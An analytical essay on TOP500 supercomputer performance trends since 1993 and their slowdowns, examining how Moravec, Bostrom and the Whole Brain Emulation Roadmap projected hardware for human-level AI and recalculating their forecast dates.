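# TOP500 supercomputer trends as a basis for projecting the compute available to AI

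## The TOP500 list, its growth since 1993 and its slowdown after 2008

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners have submitted a result. It has come out every June and November since 1993. A supercomputer combines thousands of processors on a single problem, and the list ranks these machines by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations. Few other records of computing power have used the same test for so long, so people trying to predict when human-level AI will arrive have often used this one. They usually estimate how much computing power such an AI would need, then extend the list's trend to find the year it reaches that level.

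That method conflates three quantities that have grown at different rates: the speed of the fastest listed machine, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the computing power AI developers use. The list measures only the speed of the machines on it.

### How a machine gets onto the list

In the mid-1980s Hans Meuer, who ran the computing centre at the University of Mannheim, started counting the world's supercomputers and presenting the totals at a small annual conference. By the end of the decade the totals meant little, because the machines on sale differed so much in size. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, recall trying other measures for two years before they decided to rank a fixed number of machines by measured speed. The first edition was meant as a one-off for the Mannheim conference. According to TOP500 (2026),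 the project that compiles the list, a second edition in November 1993 showed how much people could learn by comparing the two.

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on the LINPACK benchmark, in a version for large machines called HPL. The list's founders chose LINPACK largely because results already existed for most of the machines they wanted to rank. The main alternative, a set of NASA benchmarks, would have covered at most 40 percent of them. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) per second. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop/s 10^12, a petaflop/s 10^15 and an exaflop/s 10^18.

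To make an entry, the operator has the machine solve n linear equations in n unknowns, with nearly all the coefficients non-zero. The standard method takes roughly (2/3)n³ operations. Dividing that by the time t gives the machine's score, Rmax:

Rmax ≈ (2/3)n³ / t

For a system of n = 20 million linear equations, the coefficients fill 3.2 petabytes at 64 bits each (a finer precision than most AI work needs), and solving it takes about 5.3 × 10^21 operations. A machine that finishes in 40 minutes has an Rmax of about 2.2 exaflop/s. The operator chooses n and usually makes it as large as memory allows. The number of operations grows with the cube of n and the amount of data only with the square, so processors spend a larger share of their time calculating in larger runs.

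The number of operations is calculated from a formula, not counted during the run. The rules therefore prohibit algorithms that would reach the answer in fewer steps. As a result, the list's thirty years of data don't reflect progress in algorithms. This omission matters to anyone using the list to make projections about AI.

Rpeak, the other figure in each entry, is the speed the hardware could reach if every core did useful arithmetic on every tick of its clock. LineShine, the Chinese machine now in first place, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 gigahertz, so its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s equals 128 operations per core per tick. Its Rmax is 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80 percent of its Rpeak. A machine with a higher Rpeak can rank lower. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June, the American machine El Capitan has an Rpeak of 2.821 exaflop/s but reaches only 64 percent of it and comes second.

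TOP500 also requires that a machine be general-purpose and stay in use, and disqualifies systems that someone has put together just to run LINPACK.

LINPACK measures speed at solving linear equations, and it overstates how fast supercomputers run other work, in some cases by a lot. Its growth trend seems fairly reliable, however. Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's No. 1 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific applications on supercomputers. Between 1993 and 2014 the winning applications ran on average at half the LINPACK speed of the top machine, but the growth rates were close, at 85 percent a year for the applications and 89 percent for the top machines. Prize entries are showpieces, and Strohmaier and colleagues concede that they are arguably no more representative than LINPACK. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on memory, LineShine reaches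 0.022 exaflop/s, one percent of its Rmax.

### Three curves and their doubling times

Most discussions of the list's growth use one of three curves. One follows the Rmax of the machine in first place. Another follows the entry level, the Rmax of the machine in 500th place. The third is the aggregate, the sum of all 500. (Some sources plot the average, which is the aggregate divided by 500 and so has the same shape.) All three have grown more or less exponentially, so the natural summary is a doubling time:

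doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

In June 1993 the fastest machine ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s. In June 2026 LineShine ran at 2.198 exaflop/s, about 37 million times as fast. That is about 25 doublings in 33 years, or one every 1.3 years. At that average rate, a tenfold increase takes a little over four years.

An average over 33 years hides most of the changes in growth. In the table below, the first two entry-level rows come from curves that Strohmaier and colleagues fitted to many editions of the list. Each of the other rows is calculated from only two endpoints.

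| Curve | Period | From | To | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | June 1993 – Nov. 2008 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 1.105 petaflop/s | 89% | 1.1 years |
| No. 1 | Nov. 2008 – Nov. 2013 | 1.105 petaflop/s | 33.9 petaflop/s | 98% | 1.0 years |
| No. 1 | Nov. 2013 – June 2026 | 33.9 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Entry level | 1993 – 2008 | fitted | fitted | 91% | 1.1 years |
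| Entry level | 2008 – 2015 | fitted | fitted | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Entry level | mid-2015 – June 2020 | 165 teraflop/s | 1.23 petaflop/s | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Entry level | June 2020 – June 2026 | 1.23 petaflop/s | 2.66 petaflop/s | 14% | 5.4 years |
| Aggregate | June 2020 – June 2026 | 2.22 exaflop/s | 18.74 exaflop/s | 43% | 1.9 years |

Growth at the entry level of the TOP500 list slowed in 2008, the date usually given for the slowdown, falling from about 90 percent a year to 55. The No. 1 machine kept its old pace for another five years, until the Chinese system Tianhe-2, and then slowed. Splitting the No. 1 record at 2008 gives a doubling time of 1.1 years before and 1.6 years after, but the second figure combines the fast growth up to Tianhe-2 with the slower growth that followed.

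The choice of endpoints can distort growth estimates for the No. 1 system, because its speed rises in jumps. Japan's Earth Simulator multiplied the top speed by five in 2002, and the record was unchanged a year later. Tianhe-2 was not far enough above the earlier trend to create a false bend in 2013. Extending the pre-2008 trend gives about 27 petaflop/s for November 2013, compared with an actual 33.9.

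Strohmaier and colleagues also date the slowdown in average performance, and therefore in total performance, to 2013. This makes sense if a few very large machines supply much of the total. The total then follows the top of the list, and growth at the bottom can slow years before growth in the total does.

### The list since 2020

The curves have since moved much further apart. TOP500 (2020) gave an aggregate of 2.22 exaflop/s and an entry level of 1.23 petaflop/s for June 2020. By June 2026 the aggregate had grown more than eightfold, while the entry level had little more than doubled. Over the same period, the average machine went from 3.6 times as fast as the last-place machine to 14 times as fast. The ten fastest machines now supply 53 percent of the aggregate, up from 42 percent in November 2020.

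Growth in the TOP500's combined performance has become uneven, as the June 2026 edition shows. The total rose by 3.75 exaflop/s in six months, and a single system, LineShine, accounted for 2.2 exaflop/s of that.

The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", and its top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). The Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that aggregate performance rose 4.4 percent to 19.57 exaflop/s and the entry level rose 7.3 percent to 2.857 petaflop/s. Including this edition hardly changes the doubling times since June 2020, which are about 2.0 years for the aggregate and 5.3 years for the entry level.

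The growth rate of the TOP500 over the same six years is either 14 percent or 43 percent a year, depending on which curve is used. Before 2008, the choice of curve made little difference to the growth rate.

### Why growth slowed

The best evidence is on the first slowdown, in 2008. Strohmaier and colleagues took the new machines in each edition of the list, excluding those with accelerators or other special processors, and split their speed into the number of processor sockets (each holds one chip) and the speed per socket. Speed per socket grew by a steady 45 percent a year before and after 2008, while growth in the number of sockets fell from 29 percent a year to 7 percent. The later rates combine to 1.45 × 1.07 ≈ 1.55, which matches the yearly growth they measured for the entry level. On a logarithmic scale, the change in socket growth accounts for about nine tenths of the slowdown.

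This fits poorly with the most common explanation, the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM calculated that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor k, it switches k times as fast on 1/k² of the power, and k² as many fit in the same area. The chip gets much faster and runs no hotter. This scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because at still lower voltages transistors leak too much current when switched off. Clock speeds levelled off, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more cores on each chip.

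If this had caused the 2008 slowdown directly, speed per socket should have grown more slowly, but it did not, because extra cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core. It also happened a few years before the slowdown. An indirect effect is more plausible. Once voltage stops falling, each further gain in speed takes more electricity than it used to, and a machine room can supply and cool only so much. That would limit the number of chips, and it is the growth in that number that slowed.

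Power looks to have been a constraint on the largest machines by 2020. TOP500 calculated that year that a one-exaflop/s machine would draw 38 megawatts even if it matched the most energy-efficient machine on the list. LineShine is five times as fast as Japan's Fugaku, the No. 1 of 2020, with a factor of 3.5 coming from better efficiency and only 1.4 from drawing more power (42 megawatts against 30). These figures don't show whether power was already a constraint in 2008, or whether it limits the much smaller machines near the bottom of the list.

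Tight budgets after the 2008 recession fit the date of the first bend better than anything else, and the number of chips is what a tight budget would cut. They also fit the difference between the curves if governments protected their flagship machines while universities and companies economised. But a recession should lower the curve for a few years, after which it should climb at the old rate again. The entry level was still growing at the lower rate in 2015 and has slowed further since. The recession may have started the bend, but it can't explain why growth has stayed low.

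Replacement of old machines slowed only after 2012. Until then, an average of about 190 of the 500 systems were new in each edition, enough to renew the whole list in about 16 months. That rate held for some four years after growth in the entry level slowed in 2008, so slower replacement can't explain that slowdown, though it fits the one in 2013 well. It also fits the recent stagnation at the bottom of the list, because the entry level rises when new machines push old ones off. If 190 faster machines arrive, the new No. 500 is roughly the old No. 310; if 27 arrive, it is the old No. 473, which is barely faster than the machine it replaces. The November 2020 edition had the fewest new entries up to that time. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* counted 45 in November 2025, and a year later there were 27. At that rate, a full renewal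 would take over nine years.

Slow replacement doesn't fully explain the slowdown, since something must have made owners keep their machines longer. One possible reason is that large laboratories delayed purchases to wait for exascale machines, which perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s. The timing rules this out for 2008, when the first petaflop/s machine had only just appeared. Waiting could have contributed to the second bend and to the flat list of late 2020. But those buyers should have returned once exascale machines were on sale, and instead the number of new systems has fallen to its lowest point four years after the first exascale machine.

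The organisers explain the 2020s differently. In a remark that 翁 relays from the trade publication Network World, they say that growth has shifted to "AI factories", and from machines for record-size problems to machines that serve many jobs at once. Many of those clusters never enter the list. This explanation fits the timing of the entry level's second slowdown. If it is right, the TOP500 now understates how fast the world is adding computing power. It does not explain the slowdowns of 2008 and 2013, when AI used little of the world's large-scale computing.

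### The exascale forecast

The list's first teraflop/s machine, ASCI Red, dates from 1997, and its first petaflop/s machine, Roadrunner, from 2008, a thousandfold increase in eleven years. Forecasters who extended the trend in 2007 and 2008 expected another thousandfold increase, to an exaflop/s, by 2018. This was slightly optimistic even if the trend held, since growth of 89 percent a year from Roadrunner's 1.105 petaflop/s in November 2008 reaches an exaflop/s in the middle of 2019.

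Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached an exaflop/s in May 2022, according to Command Linux. Fugaku had passed an exaflop/s in 2020, but only on a benchmark that allows lower precision. The ten-year forecast was off by about four years.

The four-year error was still growing when Frontier arrived. Had the top machine kept to the pre-2008 trend, it would have reached about 80 exaflop/s by June 2026, some 36 times LineShine's speed. For the forecast's first five years, anyone who looked only at first place had no reason to revise the date, since the top machine was ahead of the old trend in November 2013. The entry level, however, had been growing more slowly since 2008.

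In 2015 the list's editors, Strohmaier and colleagues, predicted that the largest systems would become about 100 times faster over the following decade, rather than the 1,000 times implied by the historical trend. In November 2025 the top machine, El Capitan, was 53 times as fast as the leader of 2015. The list's entry level grew more slowly. At the 55 percent a year they had measured, it would have risen from 165 teraflop/s in mid-2015 to about 20 petaflop/s in June 2026, but it reached only 2.66 petaflop/s.

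## Forecasts from the fastest machine: Moravec and Bostrom

To date human-level AI from the list's trend, a forecaster needs an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Call that estimate C, in operations per second, and call the speed of today's fastest machine R. Closing the gap takes log2(C/R) doublings, so if speed doubles every T years,

date = today + T × log2(C/R)

With C = 10^14 and R = 10^12, for example, the gap is a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. Closing it takes just under seven years if speed doubles every 12 months and ten years if it doubles every 18.

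A bad estimate of C moves the forecast date fairly little, because the date depends on the logarithm of C. If the brain needs ten times as many operations as the forecaster thought, the date comes 3.3 doublings later. That is 3.3 years with a 12-month doubling time, five years with 18 months, and seven years at the pace the No. 1 machine has kept since 2013. An error in T scales the whole wait, so it moves the date more the further ahead the date lies.

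Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both made forecasts of this kind at the end of 1997. They started from machines of about the same speed, and Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec. Their dates still differ by more than a decade, mainly because Moravec did not expect anyone to buy one of the fastest supercomputers for AI.

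### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because programmers had already written robot vision software that does a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

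Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, an older measure that converts only roughly to FLOP/s). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have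 been about as easy to believe.

Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That correction lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 operations per second, although Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Another of Sandberg's calculations does give a higher figure. He treated the cortex as 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons, with each column linked to one percent of the others. With 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, that makes 10^16 operations per second.

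Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size. He granted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain. The estimates in this exchange run from 10^12 to 10^16, a gap that would take computers 13 to 20 years to cover at the doubling times of the day.

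### Why Moravec waited for a $1,000 computer

Moravec wrote that the largest supercomputers were "within a factor of a hundred" of the brain and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. Both statements hold up. TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists the No. 1 machine of November 1997 with an Rmax of 1.338 teraflop/s, about 1/75 of the 10^14 estimate for the brain. Eleven years later, Roadrunner reached eleven times that estimate.

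He nevertheless predicted humanlike machines for the 2020s. A top supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, and its owners needed it for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could run. Moravec saw no reason to devote one to producing a single artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

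In the formula, R then becomes the speed of a cheap computer and T becomes the doubling time of speed per dollar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rates the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS requires a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings, which would take until 2017 with a doubling time of 12 months and until 2027 with one of 18 months.

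Moravec had a historical reason to distrust the fastest machine as a guide to the computing power available to AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. AI laboratories used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so the drop in spending per machine cancelled out the gains in speed per dollar. By 1998 an AI program had about 500 MIPS available, still some 2,700 times less than ASCI Red.

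### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or the best-equipped researcher's. If it depends on the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best-equipped researcher's, Moravec had to show how much computing power the best-equipped researchers had actually had since 1960.

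Moravec answered that concentrating all the equipment at one percent of the sites would have made their computers a hundred times as powerful, a gain of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that those sites would still be better off. Their computers would be ten times as powerful, a gain of 3.3 years by the formula.

Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year to run, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The computers are fast enough in year 20. If fewer researchers share the same total computing budget, their computers are fast enough sooner, in year 19 for 500 researchers, year 17 for 125, and year 14 for ten. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson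 replied that the model omits what matters, which is how many trials AI takes and how that work depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

Hanson's argument seems stronger. He also suspected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and vision, came from fields where computing was the obvious limit, while in other fields researchers lacked encoded knowledge. Moravec continued to call computing power the pacing factor, but he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly got 100 teraops (10^14 operations per second, his figure for the brain), other bottlenecks would appear.

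Another commentator, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI is possible. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the need. He preferred to wait, because the computing power available grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially over time. In hindsight this is the weakest part of his argument, because companies later spent billions on machines for AI. He did allow that Microsoft or someone else might one day give its researchers much more computing power.

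### Moravec's earlier forecasts

The 1998 date was the latest of several. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed what he had expected at each stage:

| When he made the forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
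| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The forecast from the late 1970s was right about the hardware. ASCI Red, at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, passed 10^12 in 1997. By then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain, partly because he switched from neuron numbers to volume when scaling up the retina. That was a sound reason, but one careful forecaster's own figures for C still differ by a factor of 100.

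Between the last two rows, he made the target ten times as fast and cut its price to a tenth, but the date hardly changed because he had found that the price of computing was falling faster than he had assumed.

### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept to the fastest machine. He used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower estimate and worked out an upper one by counting signals in the brain:

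10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

He gave this as 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so repeat the same signal.

Bostrom put the speed of the fastest supercomputer at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, which lies between ASCI Red's Rmax and its Rpeak. He took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every 18 months, though recent data suggested 12 months. From these figures he projected that supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 in about 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time.

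His later pair of dates, 2015 and 2024, does not quite follow from 10^17. Going from 1.5 × 10^12 to 10^17 takes 16.0 doublings, which leads from December 1997 to about the start of 2014 or the start of 2022. Reaching the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 takes 17.3 doublings and gives exactly the dates he printed, so he probably calculated with that figure. The slip is small, but anyone who checks his forecast for 10^17 should use 2014 and 2022.

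Bostrom also wrote that these would be the best experimental supercomputers in the world, and that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for comparable ones. Moravec's figures for 1998 support that estimate. A researcher with 500 MIPS was eleven doublings behind ASCI Red, or eleven years if speed doubled every year.

### The postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008. In October 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10-teraops machine from IBM for 2000, which he considered on schedule or slightly ahead. The machine, ASCI White, took first place in November 2000, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. In June 2001 its Rmax was 7.2 teraflop/s, close to the 7.6 implied for that date by an 18-month doubling time, the slow end of his range.

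In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing faster than expected, because IBM planned for a machine called Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 operations per second around 2005. In November 2005 TOP500 listed BlueGene/L at 280.6 teraflop/s, less than a third of the planned speed, and no other machine had ever passed 100 teraflop/s. IBM's plan turned out to be poor evidence that the trend had sped up.

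Bostrom made a more useful change in the same postscript, where he redefined Moore's law in terms of the computing power that a fixed sum buys, after inflation. He noted that this had so far grown as fast as processor speed but might not continue to. The relevant quantity for predicting superintelligence, he wrote, is the computing power one can buy for, say, $100 million.

By October 2005 BlueGene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also raised his upper estimate of the computing power needed, drawing on the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which was about to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail on a machine of 22.8 teraflop/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. That figure is consistent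 with a brain of 10^10 neurons; using the 10^11 in his original paper would make it ten times higher. Even the lower figure is nine times the speed of LineShine, the fastest machine today.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom clarified his conclusion. In 1997 he had outlined "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the century. He wrote that he had never meant to rule out a case against it, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 percent.

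### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The speed of the fastest listed machine rose from 70.72 teraflop/s in November 2004 (Network Computing, *Top Supercomputers Revealed*, 2005) to 136.8 teraflop/s in June 2005 (TOP500, *June 2005*, 2005). The top speed passed 10^17 flop/s, or 100 petaflop/s, in June 2018, when TOP500 listed Summit, at Oak Ridge, at 122.3 petaflop/s. The previous leader, China's Sunway TaihuLight, had reached 93 petaflop/s.

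| Speed | Bostrom's dates | Recalculated | No. 1 passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2004–2007 | June 2005 (BlueGene/L) |
| 10^17 | 2015 or 2024 | 2014 or 2022 | June 2018 (Summit) |

From ASCI Red in November 1997 to Summit, the top speed doubled every 15.0 months on average, halfway between Bostrom's figures of 12 and 18 months. This is very good for a forecast over two decades, and it held despite the slowdown, without which the top machine would have reached 10^17 around the end of 2015. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and the top machine fell behind its earlier trend soon after 2013.

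He was partly lucky, though. He took his doubling times from processors, but Strohmaier and colleagues measured growth in speed per chip that amounts to a doubling only every 22 months. At that rate, the top machine would not reach 10^17 until late 2027. Much of the difference came from owners buying machines with more chips.

Moravec's $1,000 machine has arrived too, if one counts at low precision. $1,000 in 1998 corresponds to about $2,070 now, based on the October figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) and the 1998 average in the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026). Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) put the RTX 5080, a graphics card for gamers, at $2,000, or $970 in 1998 dollars. NVIDIA specifies a peak speed of 112.6 teraflop/s at 16 bits, just above Moravec's 10^14, and 56.3 at 32 bits, just over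 half of it. At 64 bits, the precision of LINPACK, such chips run at a sixty-fourth of their 32-bit rate, according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*. For the RTX 5080, that is 0.9 teraflop/s, less than ASCI Red reached in 1997.

At list prices, the 32-bit mark was reached earlier. The larger RTX 5090, with a peak of 104.8 teraflop/s at 32 bits, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. That is about $1,030 in 1998 dollars. In November 2026 the cheapest one at a large American retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. That is about $3,190 in 1998 dollars, so the card's speed per dollar had fallen since its launch.

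Moravec's forecast of the 2020s was right on speed, although these figures are peak rates for a card that still needs a computer around it, and 16-bit matrix arithmetic is a narrower task than the mixed instructions he had in mind. The card falls further short on memory. Moravec expected a brain to need 100 million megabytes, on the rule that computers have about one megabyte for every MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, over 6,000 times too little.

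### From hardware to human-level AI

If C is right, the formula gives the year in which some machine performs as many operations per second as a brain. It does not give a date for human-level AI, which also requires AI researchers to have access to such a machine and know what to run on it.

Critics can point out that BlueGene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, but nobody built a human-level AI that year or in the next ten. Włodzisław Duch made the underlying argument in the 1998 commentary, where he wrote that speed was one necessary condition and the right structure another. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had put great emphasis on the number of logical inferences its machines would make per second, and not much came of it. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. A human brain is only 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while he put the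 shortfall in computing power at a factor of 100 million.

The objection is weaker than it looks against Moravec, because he never expected a supercomputer to produce AI in 2005. He also distinguished training from use. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning, and each robot would get a copy of the result. Given his estimate of the brain's computing power, the training machine would need to perform 10^17 operations per second, and no machine on the list was that fast until 2018.

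Bostrom has a more explicit defence, because he allowed up to ten years for access and treated software as a separate condition with its own date. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would provide the necessary knowledge of the brain in about fifteen years, by 2012. His forecast is therefore consistent with there being a fast machine but no artificial mind in 2005.

This defence is only partial. On Bostrom's lower estimate, the hardware existed in 2005 and should have reached AI laboratories by 2015, and he expected the software knowledge by 2012. All the conditions should therefore have been in place by 2015, but human-level AI did not exist then. Either 10^14 was too low or his guess about software was too early, and we cannot tell which from the hardware record. Bostrom also misjudged how AI would be developed. He expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, and he thought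 that backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks, worked well only up to a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train the largest AI models.

On Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second, the forecast has until 2028 to come true. Summit passed that speed in 2018, and Bostrom allowed ten years for access.

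## Forecasts from the price of computing: the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and AI Impacts

When Bostrom redefined Moore's law in 2000 as the computing power that a fixed sum buys, he moved from the speed of machines to their price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar. The two differ by the size of the budget:

speed of a machine = price of the machine × speed per dollar

A new record can come from better technology or a bigger budget, and the TOP500 does not list prices. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, which compares supercomputer prices since 1977, gives a price of $72 million in 2023 dollars for ASCI Red, the No. 1 machine of 1997. El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025), and LLNL (2024), which runs it, reported an Rmax of 1.742 exaflop/s. From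 1997 to 2024, the top speed grew 1.3 million times and the price of the top machine grew about eight times. Speed rose tenfold every 4.4 years, while speed per dollar, the more relevant measure for a fixed budget, rose tenfold every 5.2 years.

### Three growth rates in the Roadmap

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, known as the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) used price-performance to estimate when the hardware for whole brain emulation would become affordable. Emulating a brain means scanning it in detail and running a software model that behaves as the original would. The computing required depends on the model's level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for eight levels, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. For each level, they calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy the hardware.

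Sandberg and Bostrom had three growth rates to choose from. The slowest, tenfold every 6.4 years, comes from commodity computers. In a large collection of processor prices, inflation-adjusted MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9. Among machines for which they had both measures, they found that FLOP/s grew a little more slowly than MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89. Their formula for commodity computers uses 0.88, and dividing 5.6 by that gives 6.4. A direct fit to LINPACK speed per dollar gave tenfold growth every 7.7 years, but from noisier data.

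The next rate, a tenfold increase every 3.9 years, describes the speed of the machine in 500th place on the TOP500. The Roadmap argues that an emulation project would be large enough to get a machine of that class, which in 2008 cost around $10 million and ran at about 9 teraflop/s. Its formula gives an entry level of about 350 petaflop/s for June 2026. The actual entry level was 2.66 petaflop/s, about 130 times lower.

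The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap describes its fastest growth rate, tenfold every 3.7 years, as supercomputer price-performance. But its appendix contains no series of supercomputer prices. The rate is the growth in the speed of TOP500 machines between 1993 and 2008, and the only price behind the trend is Roadrunner's, about $100 million. Together these give 10.26 megaflop/s per dollar in 2008, growing at the same rate as the speed of the listed machines. This method counts bigger budgets as better technology, which a price-performance trend is supposed to avoid.

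The error was modest up to 2008. Roadrunner cost $140 million in 2023 dollars by The Next Platform's figure, about twice the price of ASCI Red. Between those two machines, speed grew tenfold every 3.8 years and speed per dollar grew tenfold every 4.2 years. The gap became much larger in the following years.

### Working through one row

A model of spiking neurons, which represents each neuron and connection in simple form, needs 10^18 FLOP/s in the Roadmap's table. (The inputs are 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second. They multiply to 10^19, which would make each date below one tenfold time later.) To get 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million, a dollar has to buy 10^12 FLOP/s, or a million megaflop/s. On the commodity trend, which starts from 2.33 megaflop/s per dollar in 2007, that happens at

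t = 2007 + 6.36 × log10(10^6 / 2.33) ≈ 2042.8

which agrees with the 2042 in the table. On the supercomputer trend the same calculation gives

t = 2008 + 3.7 × log10(10^6 / 10.26) ≈ 2026.5

but the table has 2019. That is three tenfold times after 2008, so the column must start from 10^15 FLOP/s for $1 million in 2008. Roadrunner had that speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite it in a footnote at the starting point, but it cost a hundred times as much. Their adjustment for a $1 billion crash programme makes the mistake easy to see. They subtract 11.1 years, which puts an exaflop/s machine in 2008: a thousand Roadrunners for the price of ten.

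Correcting the price adds two tenfold times, or 7.4 years, to every date in the supercomputer column:

| Model of the brain | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Corrected | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| Detailed electrical models of neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |

The main conclusion of the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap is that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if detailed electrical models are enough. A date of 2041 is still consistent with that. On the commodity trend, emulation before mid-century would take a $1 billion project, which brings the date forward from 2068 to 2049.

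### What 10^18 operations per second has cost

In 2019 nobody could buy 10^18 FLOP/s at any price. Frontier reached 1.102 exaflop/s in 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022), and cost $600 million, according to ORNL's *The Journey to Frontier*. That is $544 million per exaflop/s. Ignoring inflation, the corrected supercomputer trend gives 2016 for a machine of that speed and price and the commodity trend gives 2025, so Frontier arrived closer to the commodity date.

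The longer record also supports the slower trend. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, the inflation-adjusted price of a gigaflop/s on LINPACK fell by a factor of about 400 in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.3 years. This is almost exactly the commodity rate. If that rate continues, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits around 2041. Two machines are weak evidence for a growth rate, but the Roadmap's cautious column has so far been more accurate for supercomputers.

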